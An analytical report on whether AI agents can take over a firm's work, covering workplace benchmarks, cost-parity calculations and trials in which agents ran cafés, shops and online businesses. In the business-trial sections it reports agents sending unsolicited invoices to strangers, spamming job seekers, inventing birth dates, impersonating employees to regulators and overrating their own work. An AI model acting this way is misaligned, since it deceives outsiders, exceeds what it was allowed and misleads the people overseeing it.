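The ORGWorld benchmark tests whether an agent can complete a whole working day. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes 56 simulated companies, each with nine workplace systems, a 29-document handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent answers routine requests while working on a project involving several departments, and new tasks can arrive during the day. It passes only if it completes every required duty and does nothing the rules forbid, and there is no partial credit.

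Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the nine-hour days, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models tested passed fewer than 20%. So a firm's choice of model could matter more here than further improvement in the leading model.

Fable 5.2's result is impressive for a test this strict, but a firm would still need someone to supervise the agent. If the agent has an independent 69.6% chance of passing each day, it would pass all five days of a work week only 16% of the time. A failed day might involve only a late reply or something as serious as a forbidden payment, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish between them.

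The simulated colleagues are also probably easier to work with than real ones. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark, notes that the people in ORGWorld follow scripts written by its developers. A real salesperson at the dental firm might promise a discount by phone and forget to record it, and no handbook would help the agent find out.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid freelancers to do, including 3D design, animation, architecture, data analysis and web apps. An AI passes a project if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 passes 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 passes 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passes 6.3%. The best score at the benchmark's release, less than a year earlier, was 2.5%. Fable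 5 is an earlier version of the model in Epoch's November test, so today's best models would probably score higher.

The dental firm rarely needs a 3D model of a ring, so it shouldn't read 15.8% as the share of its own work that AI could do. The kinds of failure are more relevant. In one project, the client wanted a redesigned bathroom with a 3D model and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client would have to open the model in the right software to discover this.

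AI checkers often miss such faults. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match the overall human pass rate on earlier models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human evaluators did. For Opus 4.8, it passed more than twice as many as the humans did. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm choose between two agents. But a firm that relied on it to decide which work to deliver would send clients a lot that they would reject.

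If better agents make faults that are harder to see, a checker tuned on last year's work becomes too lenient. At the stage where AI does a function's work and also checks most of it, the firm may then believe it has reached the acceptance bar when it hasn't.

The Remote Labor Index also records how long each project took the professional. Agents did as well on longer projects as on shorter ones, and perhaps slightly better. They couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a specialist, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The Center therefore decided against calculating a time horizon from these data.

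### Length, judgement or missing context

| Work tested | What counts as success | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch's tasks, October (Hong and colleagues) | Every rubric item met | None fully met, with an average of 65% of items |
| Delegated research tasks of two to four hours (OpenAI) | Agent finishes without help | 46% of tasks |
| ORGWorld (EconoTimes) | All duties done, no rule broken | 69.6% of days |
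| Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety) | At least as good as a professional's work | 15.8% of projects |
| Tax assignments (Surge AI) | 95% on the rubric | 10.8% of attempts |

Task length explains these results poorly. Agents pass most of ORGWorld's nine-hour days but fail at Epoch's graphics, which a designer could presumably make in much less time. The nine hours are measured on a simulated clock, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's task lengths. But the Remote Labor Index measures length in human working time, and it shows no fall in success on longer projects. A longer time horizon would help agents rebuild the dental firm's calendar, but it might do little to improve a two-hour proposal that they already write quickly but poorly.

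Missing context matters more, and the dental firm could supply much of it. ORGWorld's agents have a handbook, but the dental firm's refund rules may exist only in the heads of its support staff. If so, writing them down could let the firm hand over support sooner, even if AI doesn't improve. But missing context can't be the main problem at Epoch, where the models had about as much context as a new employee would. The freelance projects came with the client's brief and files, and agents still did worse than the professional on most of them.

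The failures at Epoch suggest a weakness in judgement, which here means deciding what a good result would look like and noticing when the work falls short.

 

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". The Center for AI Safety likewise found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and got better results by having a second agent criticise each draft.

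How much each gap matters probably varies by function. Support at the dental firm mostly needs context, because its tickets are short and its rules are easy to write down. Engineering needs context and longer horizons, and tests can catch many of the faults. Sales proposals and most of management depend on judgement, so AI will probably take them over last, even if agents can already work for long enough.

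The firm could use 30 old proposals to find out why an agent's drafts need correction. It would have the agent write each proposal four times: once from the client's request alone, once in short sections, once with the salesperson's notes on the client, and once with a checklist of what a good proposal contains. The founder would then mark which drafts they would send unedited, without knowing which version was which. The problem is the length of the task if short sections help most, or missing context if the notes help most. If only the checklist helps, the firm still needs a person who knows what belongs on it.

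## Cost parity with human staff

An agent whose work often needs correction can still save a firm money if its attempts are cheap and the bad ones are easy to reject. Whether AI reaches cost parity with staff depends much more on people's time than on the price of computing.

### The cost of an accepted result

For work done by AI, the formula is:

cost per accepted result = (running cost + review cost) ÷ chance of acceptance + expected loss from missed errors

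Running cost is what the firm pays for computing during one attempt, and review cost is what it pays someone to check the result. Dividing the sum of these costs by the chance that an attempt is accepted accounts for retries.

Suppose an engineer at the dental-software firm costs $75 an hour, so an eight-hour task costs $600. An agent costs $27 per attempt, and half of its attempts pass. If the engineer spends one hour reviewing each attempt, an accepted result costs (27 + 75) ÷ 0.5 = $204, about a third of the cost of having the engineer do the task. If each review takes four hours, an accepted result costs (27 + 300) ÷ 0.5 = $654, and the firm would do better to give the task to the engineer.

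Cheaper computing makes little difference. Cutting the running cost tenfold, to $2.70, lowers the two totals to $155 and $605, so the task with four hours of review still costs more than the engineer. Halving the review time instead would lower that task's total to $354. This favours tasks whose success a firm can check quickly and automatically. A good test for double-booked appointments might cut the firm's costs more than a year of falling AI prices would.

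The comparison should also include the cost of any review of human work. If a second engineer spends an hour checking each of a colleague's fixes, the human cost is $675, and AI is slightly cheaper even with four hours of review.

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer catches every fault. If an hour of review catches only nine in ten bad attempts, the firm accepts 55% of attempts, and one in 11 accepted results is faulty. Poor review looks cheaper because the cost per accepted result, before losses from faults, falls from $204 to $185. If each fault costs $2,000, the expected loss adds $182, which brings the full cost to $367. If each fault costs more than about $4,600, the engineer is cheaper, unless the engineer also makes expensive mistakes.

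### Token prices and the cost of a task

AI companies usually charge by the token, but a firm can't tell from the token price what a task will cost. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The model cost an average of $26.54 per task across nine test suites, which is the source of the $27 in the example. Those tests aren't eight-hour engineering jobs, so the figure is only a rough guide.

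Fable 5.2 also generated almost four times as many tokens on these tests as the median competing model. A model priced at twice as much per token that generated a quarter as many would have been cheaper to run. Bills can also rise while token prices fall, if each new model generates more tokens before it answers.

### The length at which AI stops being cheaper

Longer tasks fail more often, so at some length the cost of failed attempts exceeds the saving. Let *w* be the human cost per hour and *c* the running cost of an AI attempt per task hour, meaning per hour the task would take a person. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent with half-life *T* needs an average of 2^(t ÷ T) attempts to complete a task of length *t*. If failures are free to spot, the AI cost is *c* × *t* × 2^(t ÷ T) and the human cost is *w* × *t*. They are equal at:

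t\* = T × log₂(w ÷ c)

Halving the running cost *c* adds one half-life to this limit, whereas doubling the half-life *T* doubles the limit. With *w* at $75, *c* at $3.38 ($27 spread over eight hours) and *T* at 40 hours, AI is cheaper for tasks of up to 179 hours. Halving *c* raises the limit to 219 hours, and doubling *T* raises it to 358. The running cost would have to fall 22-fold to reach 358 hours through cheaper computing alone.

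The 179-hour limit doesn't depend on retrying. Few firms would run the same project 22 times, and the agent might fail in the same way each time, but a firm could let the agent try once and have an engineer do the job if it fails. At 179 hours, that attempt costs 4.5% of the engineer's pay and has a 4.5% chance of saving it, so the firm still breaks even.

Spotting failures usually costs money, however. If review takes a fraction *r* of the task's length, at the same hourly cost, *c* becomes *c* + *r* × *w*. Even with free computing, the limit on task length is then *T* × log₂(1 ÷ *r*), which is three half-lives if a check takes an eighth as long as the task and one half-life if it takes half as long.

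*The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator for agent costs, uses the same reasoning to show that AI's cost advantage disappears quickly as tasks get longer. Its default settings assume an agent that takes 80 steps per task hour at $0.22 each and has a five-hour half-life, and a person who costs $150 an hour. With a constant hazard rate and no review, AI costs 36% as much as the person for an eight-hour task, slightly more than the person for a 16-hour task, 30 times as much for a 40-hour task and nearly 7,700 times as much for an 80-hour task.

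The calculator also offers a Weibull curve, on which success falls more slowly for long tasks. With the curve's default shape of 0.7, AI still costs about 15 times as much as the person for the 80-hour task. The table gives the longest task for which AI is cheaper, both at the default half-life and at the 40-hour half-life that the best models had reached on software tasks by November 2026, with the other inputs unchanged.

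| Half-life | Review time, as a share of task length | Limit under constant hazard | Limit under Weibull, shape 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hours | None | 15 hours | 25 hours |
| 5 hours | 20% | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| 40 hours | None | 124 hours | 201 hours |
| 40 hours | 20% | 66 hours | 82 hours |

Reviewing agents' work reduces the limit by almost half under a constant hazard rate and by more than half under the Weibull curve. It also makes the choice of curve less important, because the limit moves closer to the half-life, where both curves give a 50% success rate. A firm that reviews its agents' work can therefore estimate its limit fairly well without knowing which curve is right.

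Saving partial work further loosens the limit on how long a job can be before AI costs more than a person. Under a constant hazard rate, the calculator's default agent costs over three times as much as a person on a 24-hour job if it has to start again after every failure. If the firm splits the job into 12 two-hour pieces and spends half an hour checking each attempt, AI costs 48% as much as the person. Six four-hour pieces need fewer checks and bring this down to 42%. With longer pieces, the extra failures cost more than the firm saves on checks.

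If the firm splits a job into pieces of a fixed length, the cost grows in proportion to the job's length, so the limit applies only to work that the firm can't split, such as launching a second product.

### Whether longer horizons cost more per hour

The calculations above assume that the running cost per task hour stays fixed as agents take on longer tasks. Ord questions this assumption in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* If developers lengthen time horizons partly by letting models use more computing on each task, a new model may be able to do a week-long job well before it can do so at a reasonable price.

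Ord calculated each model's hourly cost from a METR chart by dividing the amount spent per task by the time horizon the model reached. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. At their most economical point, models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. They cost far more near their maximum horizons. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use to fall increasingly behind METR's trend.

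The evidence is weaker than that. It covers few models, all from 2025 or earlier, and Ord notes that METR had only estimated the prices for OpenAI's models, which account for most of the high figures. The method also probably overstates the cost of an hour of typical work. Success on tasks much longer than a model's 50% horizon raises that horizon, so the budget has to cover those expensive tasks, but it is then divided by the shorter horizon. In METR's data, the tokens used in successful runs near a model's 50% horizon cost around 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend from older models to newer ones. Cost is therefore unlikely to have held back the use of agents on software tasks of this kind, though it may do so on work that needs a lot of computing.

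AI research is work of that kind. METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent achieve equal results for the same money. Agents do better on smaller budgets and people on larger ones. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated from interviews with two regular contributors that each 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour.

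Agents reached expenditure horizons of between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that METR could reproduce, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real ones. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks a better set-up would have needed fewer experiments.

Running the best agent twice wouldn't double the gain. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the ones within its reach, and spending more doesn't help it reach higher ones. If the dental-software firm wanted its calendar to load faster, an agent might find the obvious improvements for a few dollars, but further improvements would need an engineer. Cost parity therefore depends on how much improvement the firm wants as well as on the length of the job.

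### What OpenAI spends on agents

OpenAI's researchers already use agents on a scale that most small firms could not afford. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI valued the median researcher's use at over $600 a day and the 90th-percentile researcher's at over $7,000, which Fortune (2026) notes is more than a tenfold gap. By October the median was $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day.

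The fourfold rise in the median fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. That pace can't last long, since it would put the median above $150,000 a day by April 2027.

At the $150 an hour that METR uses for skilled labour, a person costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The median researcher's agents cost twice that in October, and the heaviest user's cost about 19 times that. But these figures use the list prices that customers pay, and OpenAI's own computing costs are presumably lower. Its researchers probably also earn well over $150 an hour.

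OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If a team of ten gave up four people and the remaining six each used $2,400 of agents a day, the agents would cost $14,400 a day. The trade would save money only if the four people each cost the company more than $3,600 a day, or about $900,000 in a 250-day year. Some AI researchers cost that much, but the dental-software firm's engineers cost $600 a day.

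The dental firm therefore shouldn't treat OpenAI's spending as evidence that agents are worth as much to it. The survey answers are hypothetical, and OpenAI may gain far more than the firm would from finishing a project a month early. Heavy use of agents also doesn't guarantee that they do useful work.

### Parity and the acceptance bar

Even with free tokens, AI can't reach cost parity on a task if the firm never accepts its work and correcting that work takes as long as redoing it. In the opening example, with one hour of review, an accepted result costs $600, the same as the engineer, when 17% of attempts pass. Free computing would lower that threshold only to 12.5%.

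Agents at OpenAI crossed that level in 2026. The Rundown AI reports that their success rate on delegated tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. At the example's prices, the cost of an accepted result would have fallen from $785 to $291, though some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated.

A firm that reaches parity at 17% still has to pay someone to check every attempt. Dropping the review saves money only when the bad results it would have caught cost less than the review itself. Suppose a reviewer would catch every bad result, and each one that goes unchecked costs $2,000, including the cost of redoing the task. Dropping the review then saves money once about 96% of attempts are good. If a bad result costs $20,000, the threshold is 99.6%.

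Cost parity therefore triggers a handover only when the AI's work also meets the acceptance bar. If review is cheap, cost parity is enough to delegate single tasks, even when the AI succeeds only occasionally. To delegate a whole function and have staff check only samples and exceptions, a firm needs work that is good enough nearly every time. Between 17% and 96% in the example, AI is cheaper than the engineer, but the firm still needs someone to review everything. Cheaper tokens would hardly help end this period, because even free computing would leave the upper threshold at about 96%.

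### Paying more for speed

A firm may hand a task to an agent before the agent costs as little as human staff, if the agent can finish sooner. Suppose a calendar fault costs the dental-software firm $400 a day in refunds, and no engineer can start on it for two days. If an accepted fix would cost $900 from an agent tonight or $600 from the engineer, the firm would spend $300 more on the agent but avoid $800 in refunds, leaving it $500 better off. Without the refunds, it would have no reason to pay the extra $300.

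Agents can work nights and weekends without overtime. In *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) suggests that this could explain much of the productivity gain from AI. In August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, which is about the same as one agent running around the clock. He compares spending on agents to a factory's investment in machines that run several shifts.

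Shifts can't be the whole explanation, because by October agents were averaging 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, and a single agent can't exceed three. According to The Rundown AI, over two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Running agents in parallel can shorten a project even if they all work only office hours, as long as the work divides into separate parts.

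The most capable models aren't always fast enough to be worth a premium. Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes per task in the tests O'Shei describes, and took more than four minutes to begin its answer. A dentist with a patient at the desk won't wait that long for support, but an engineer who wants a code review by morning can.

Human review also limits the value of night work. If an agent finishes a fix at 2 a.m. and the reviewer starts at 9 a.m., the dentists wait seven hours to get it. The firm could pay someone to review at night, which raises the cost per accepted result, or release the fix unchecked, which makes sense only if the agent is reliable enough. Until it is, running agents around the clock is most useful for jobs long enough to fill the night.

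## Trials in which AI agents ran whole businesses

In tests of single tasks, and usually in simulated workdays, someone tells the agent what to do. The founder of the dental-software firm must decide without instructions whether to chase an unpaid invoice, ring a client who has gone quiet or look for new ones, and only the firm's results will show whether the choice was right. A trial of a whole business puts an agent in the founder's position. The agent has to find customers, keep records for weeks, handle money and decide what to do next, and strangers judge the result by buying or not buying.

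### Vending machines, real and simulated

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has run most of these trials. It began in 2025 with a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which an agent starts with $500, stocks a vending machine and pays a daily fee of $2. The Decoder reports that agents sometimes did better than people and sometimes lapsed into conspiracy theories, and that Andon Labs concluded the agents lacked long-term coherence.

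Andon Labs then tried real vending machines, starting with Project Vend at Anthropic's San Francisco office. PC Gamer reported that the first agent sold goods at a loss, invented people and meetings, and had an identity crisis. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines at AI-related companies. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs for physical jobs such as restocking. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), one such agent went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock.

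The machine at Anthropic has since done much better. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that it became "a bit boring" after six months, and that after a year people probably couldn't run it much better. Petersson isn't neutral, but his claim is plausible because an office machine sells a small range of goods to people who walk past it every day.

The current simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and is harder. Suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that pace agents would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000.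 Scores may well not keep rising linearly, though, since time horizons have grown exponentially.

The simulation also makes business easier by removing the need to advertise, since sales depend on the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price.

### A café and a shop

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona had a budget of $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Human baristas made the coffee and took orders from Mona over Slack. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating.

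Mona was much worse at buying supplies. Some days it ordered too much bread, and other days it missed the order and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves, on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

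Sales started well, at 44,000 kronor in the first two weeks, or about $330 a day, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. But the set-up and supplies cost far more than that, and Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that less than $5,000 of the budget remained by May. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with GPT, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, but sales still fell. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in.

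That comparison makes AI management look expensive, but a human manager would have cost more. The café's main problem is that it has too few customers. Even at $10 a sale, ten sales bring in $100, which is less than a barista's wages for the day.

In a larger trial, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, based on Claude, $100,000 and a three-year lease to run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco (Business Today, 2026). Luna chose the goods, commissioned a mural, and interviewed and hired the staff. It also controlled prices, opening hours and supplier contracts, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Business Today described the shop in April as reportedly profitable, but when an SFGate reporter visited in September, it had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's summary.

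In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many human managers would have done the same. However, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted.

### Bottleneck Labs' two trials

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a trial with an existing business, whereas the café and the shop started from nothing. The business was GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol received the app's code, a computer with full permissions, an email address and $350, and had 24 hours to grow the business as much as possible.

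The agent made some good changes to the code and then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying adverts from Apple or Meta. As the deadline approached, it paid $99.50 for 50 app testers and gave them an incentive to buy the app. It also changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and ended by making the app free. The business gained five users and no revenue. Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447, presumably mostly from computing costs.

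In the second trial, seven models each had $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they had unlocked computers, bank accounts, email and payment software. Their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. They spent about $360 of their own money and about $2,800 of Bottleneck Labs' money on computing.

Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, set up a service that audits public software code. When email providers limited how many messages it could send, it used the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices to customers itself, to send strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for audits they hadn't ordered. Grok collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and advertised a CV-rewriting service to them so often that one complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Bottleneck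 Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. Almost all the agents paused themselves for most of their time, and a model called Muse stayed paused for more than 40 hours without a break.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs published its newest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), on 5 December 2026. Three models each thought up and ran five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the terms. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, payment software, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could start other agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that nobody could get just by asking a chatbot.

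| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before the cost of computing. Astra ranked first because it spent the least, and an agent that spent none of its $1,000 would have done better. The ranking isn't very informative because each model ran only five businesses. For example, one of Claude's businesses, which offered same-day printing of funeral programmes, lost $503, and without it Claude's average loss would have been $128.

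Claude's results are the most useful, because it was the only model to make more than one sale. Every sale came through Google's adverts, and Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases. Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. Claude's revenue and losses imply that it spent about $1,711. At a 4% rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,642, so its five businesses would have lost a total of about $70 instead of $1,013. This estimate optimistically assumes that the extra orders cost nothing to fill, but it still supports Andon Labs' conclusion that models can't yet run a profitable business by themselves but are getting close.

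### Which failures count against the agents

The over-ordering at the café and the forgotten policy at the shop are mostly failures of capability. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona loses track of it. An ordinary stock list would have prevented much of the waste. Andon Labs could have supplied one, but a competent café manager would have started one without help. The mistake with the eggs was different because Mona had never seen the kitchen. A list of equipment, which any of the baristas could have written, might have prevented it.

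Only the longer trials could reveal much of this weakness, because an agent has little to forget in its first three days. If MMM-Bench had run for six months, memory loss might have mattered as much as weak sales.

It is harder to tell how far the agents were to blame for weak demand. Luna and the MMM-Bench agents could sell almost anything they liked, so they were responsible for any poor choice of product. But Bottleneck Labs' seven agents attracted only 11 genuine visitors between them. If each visitor had a 4% chance of buying, there would still be a 64% chance of no sales, so the lack of revenue is almost no evidence about what the agents were selling. It is better evidence that they couldn't get people's attention. That was partly their own fault, since they bought hardly any advertising, and their paid adverts were shown only 76 times by Bottleneck Labs' count.

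The agents were idle partly because of how they were scored. MMM-Bench ranked models by profit over 77 hours, so an agent that expected its adverts to lose money had good reason to buy few. Astra reasoned this way, but Andon Labs thought its conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report. A different score wouldn't fix that error of judgement, or Astra's overly strict reading of the 24-hour delivery rule, which led it to turn paying customers away.

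Muse slept for 40 hours, more than half the time it had to earn money. Sleeping can make sense for an agent that is waiting for replies, and it saves on computing. Computing for Bottleneck Labs' agents cost an average of $400 each, more than the $300 each had to invest, but nobody had told the agents to save on it.

The false invoices, the spam and the bought testers are the strongest evidence against the agents. Qwen considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but reasoned its way to sending it. The prompts made such behavior more likely because they demanded immediate money or growth and set no limits, and MMM-Bench's ban on unsolicited messages was a sensible correction. But an employee given the same vague instructions would know not to bill strangers. Giving such an agent more freedom would make the problem worse, so an owner has good reason to withhold it.

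An agent's mistakes can also burden outsiders in ways that the business's accounts don't show. Mona applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back. It also emailed suppliers with the subject "EMERGENCY" to undo its own mistakes. Willison objects that these people never agreed to take part, and wants a human to approve any action that affects outsiders. A business run that way would not be under full AI operation, and the approvals would add to its costs.

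Only people are permitted to take some of the steps in running a business. Swedes use BankID, a personal electronic identity, for official business, and Mona could apply for the seating permit because the police website didn't require it. Many American websites require a date of birth or block anything that looks automated. An agent that reaches such a step can stop, ask for help or lie, and agents did all three in the trials. Claude refused to enter a false birth date in MMM-Bench. Astra wouldn't agree to a website's terms for a business, and it asked people for help 21 times. Gemini made up birth dates twice, and finished jobs that the other models had passed to a person. PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Scoring agents only on independence would therefore reward some of the dishonesty that makes them unsafe to employ.

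Other obstacles came from the experimenters' own equipment. In the GutCheck trial, the bank's system for issuing cards was broken, and Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested the system properly. The agent tried a second card and then a direct bank transfer. This persistence would be valuable in a firm, but the trial's score didn't count it. Later the computer ran out of memory, which stopped the agent's work for three hours. Both sides share the blame for this, since the experimenters could have set up the machine better and the agent never noticed the problem.

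### An app that found customers

Listen Labs' personal-styling app had hundreds of paying customers and did far better than any of the online businesses from Andon Labs or Bottleneck Labs. The Listen Labs agent had interviewed users first, whereas Bottleneck Labs' seven agents reached 11 visitors in total, so they had almost nobody to learn from.

But an intern had chosen the business's purpose, and Listen Labs' interviewing tool gave the agent a way to reach the public, which the other agents had struggled with most. Listen Labs also sells the tool, so it has a reason to publicise this success but not similar attempts that failed. Even with hundreds of customers, the business would have lost money if finding them cost more than they paid.

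Even so, the app is evidence that an agent with access to potential customers can use what they tell it to make something some of them will buy. The dental-software firm already has that access because its clients write to support every day, and an agent could start from years of their complaints.

### What a fair trial would compare

No human teams ran businesses with $1,000 and 77 hours under MMM-Bench's rules, so we can't tell whether an average loss of $203 is bad. Human teams might have lost more, since most new businesses lose money at first and few founders expect a profit by the fourth day. The ban on unsolicited messages would have hampered people too. The dental firm's three salespeople, for example, probably call practices that have never heard of the firm as part of their job.

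The trials are also weak evidence about how an agent would run an established firm rather than a new one, and it isn't obvious whether it would do better or worse. The dental-software firm has clients who pay every month, a working product and staff who know the procedures, so an agent that took it over could neglect new customers for a quarter and still bring in most of the usual revenue. It could also do far more harm. Qwen's invoices went to strangers, who ignored them or complained, but the same invoices sent to 1,000 client practices could ruin the firm's reputation in an afternoon.

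A better trial would start with perhaps 20 small firms that already have customers. Agents would run ten of them, chosen at random, for a year, and human managers would run the rest. Both groups would have the same budgets and legal powers, with a person on call to sign documents and pass identity checks for the agents. The trial would compare the groups on profit after paying for computing and every hour of human help, on customers kept, and on harm done to outsiders. A year is long enough to include annual accounts, contract renewals and at least one pricing decision, and to expose failures of memory in the agents. Skyfall AI's plan to buy a small business and hand it to AI would cover some of this, but with only one business and no human-run business for comparison.

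Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and nobody could repeat it under identical conditions. Simulations are easy to repeat, but agents may notice that they are in one and behave differently. ZenML describes Andon Labs' compromise, "digital clones", which copy the state of a real business into a simulation. Several agents and a human manager could then each run the same café from the same starting point. However, the customers would still be simulated, so the clones would not provide the real customers that most of the agents lacked.

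The dental-software firm could run a cheaper trial with its own clients by picking 100 of its 1,000 practices at random and letting an agent manage everything for them for a year, while staff handled the other 900. If 90% of practices normally renew, a fall to 80% among the agent's clients would be unlikely to be chance. A fall to 87% could easily be chance, even though the same fall across all 1,000 practices would lose the firm 30 more clients.

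## Why steady improvement could produce a sudden handover

Time horizons, error rates and costs have mostly improved steadily, without big jumps. The handover from people to AI could still be sudden if four premises hold:

1. Firms hand over a piece of work only when AI's results clear a bar.
2. Human checking is expensive for as long as AI's work needs any.
3. The tasks in a firm depend on one another, so handing over one changes how much the firm gains from handing over the next.
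4. Firms have similar bars and compete with each other.

If all four were completely true, AI could improve for years with little effect on who does the work, and then most firms in an industry could switch to it within months. But each is only partly true, and dependence between tasks can also keep people in their jobs longer.

### How quickly a task crosses the bar

For the eight-hour engineering task in the cost example, AI is worth using with an hour of review once 17% of attempts pass, and without review once about 96% pass. The firm's decision changes at each threshold, but AI could take years to get from the first to the second.

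The number of years depends on the kind of work. On METR's software tasks, doubling GPT-5's time horizon would multiply its odds of success on a task of fixed length by about 1.75. Raising its success rate from 17% to 96% would then take 8.5 doublings, or about two and a half years if each doubling takes 3.6 months.

Success may rise more slowly on other office work. In the latest version of *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 judgements about whether a manager would accept AI's answer to a text-based task without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' acceptance rate rose from 60% to just over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, going from 17% to 96% would take about 13 years, though progress may have sped up since 2025.

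Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, because AI improves at tasks of all lengths together. In their data, making a task ten times as long lowers the acceptance rate only from 60% to 53%. With the steeper slope they calculate from METR's data, the rate would fall to 34%. Errors in the workers' time estimates are unlikely to explain the difference, since the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. A more likely explanation is that METR's tasks more often have one right answer.

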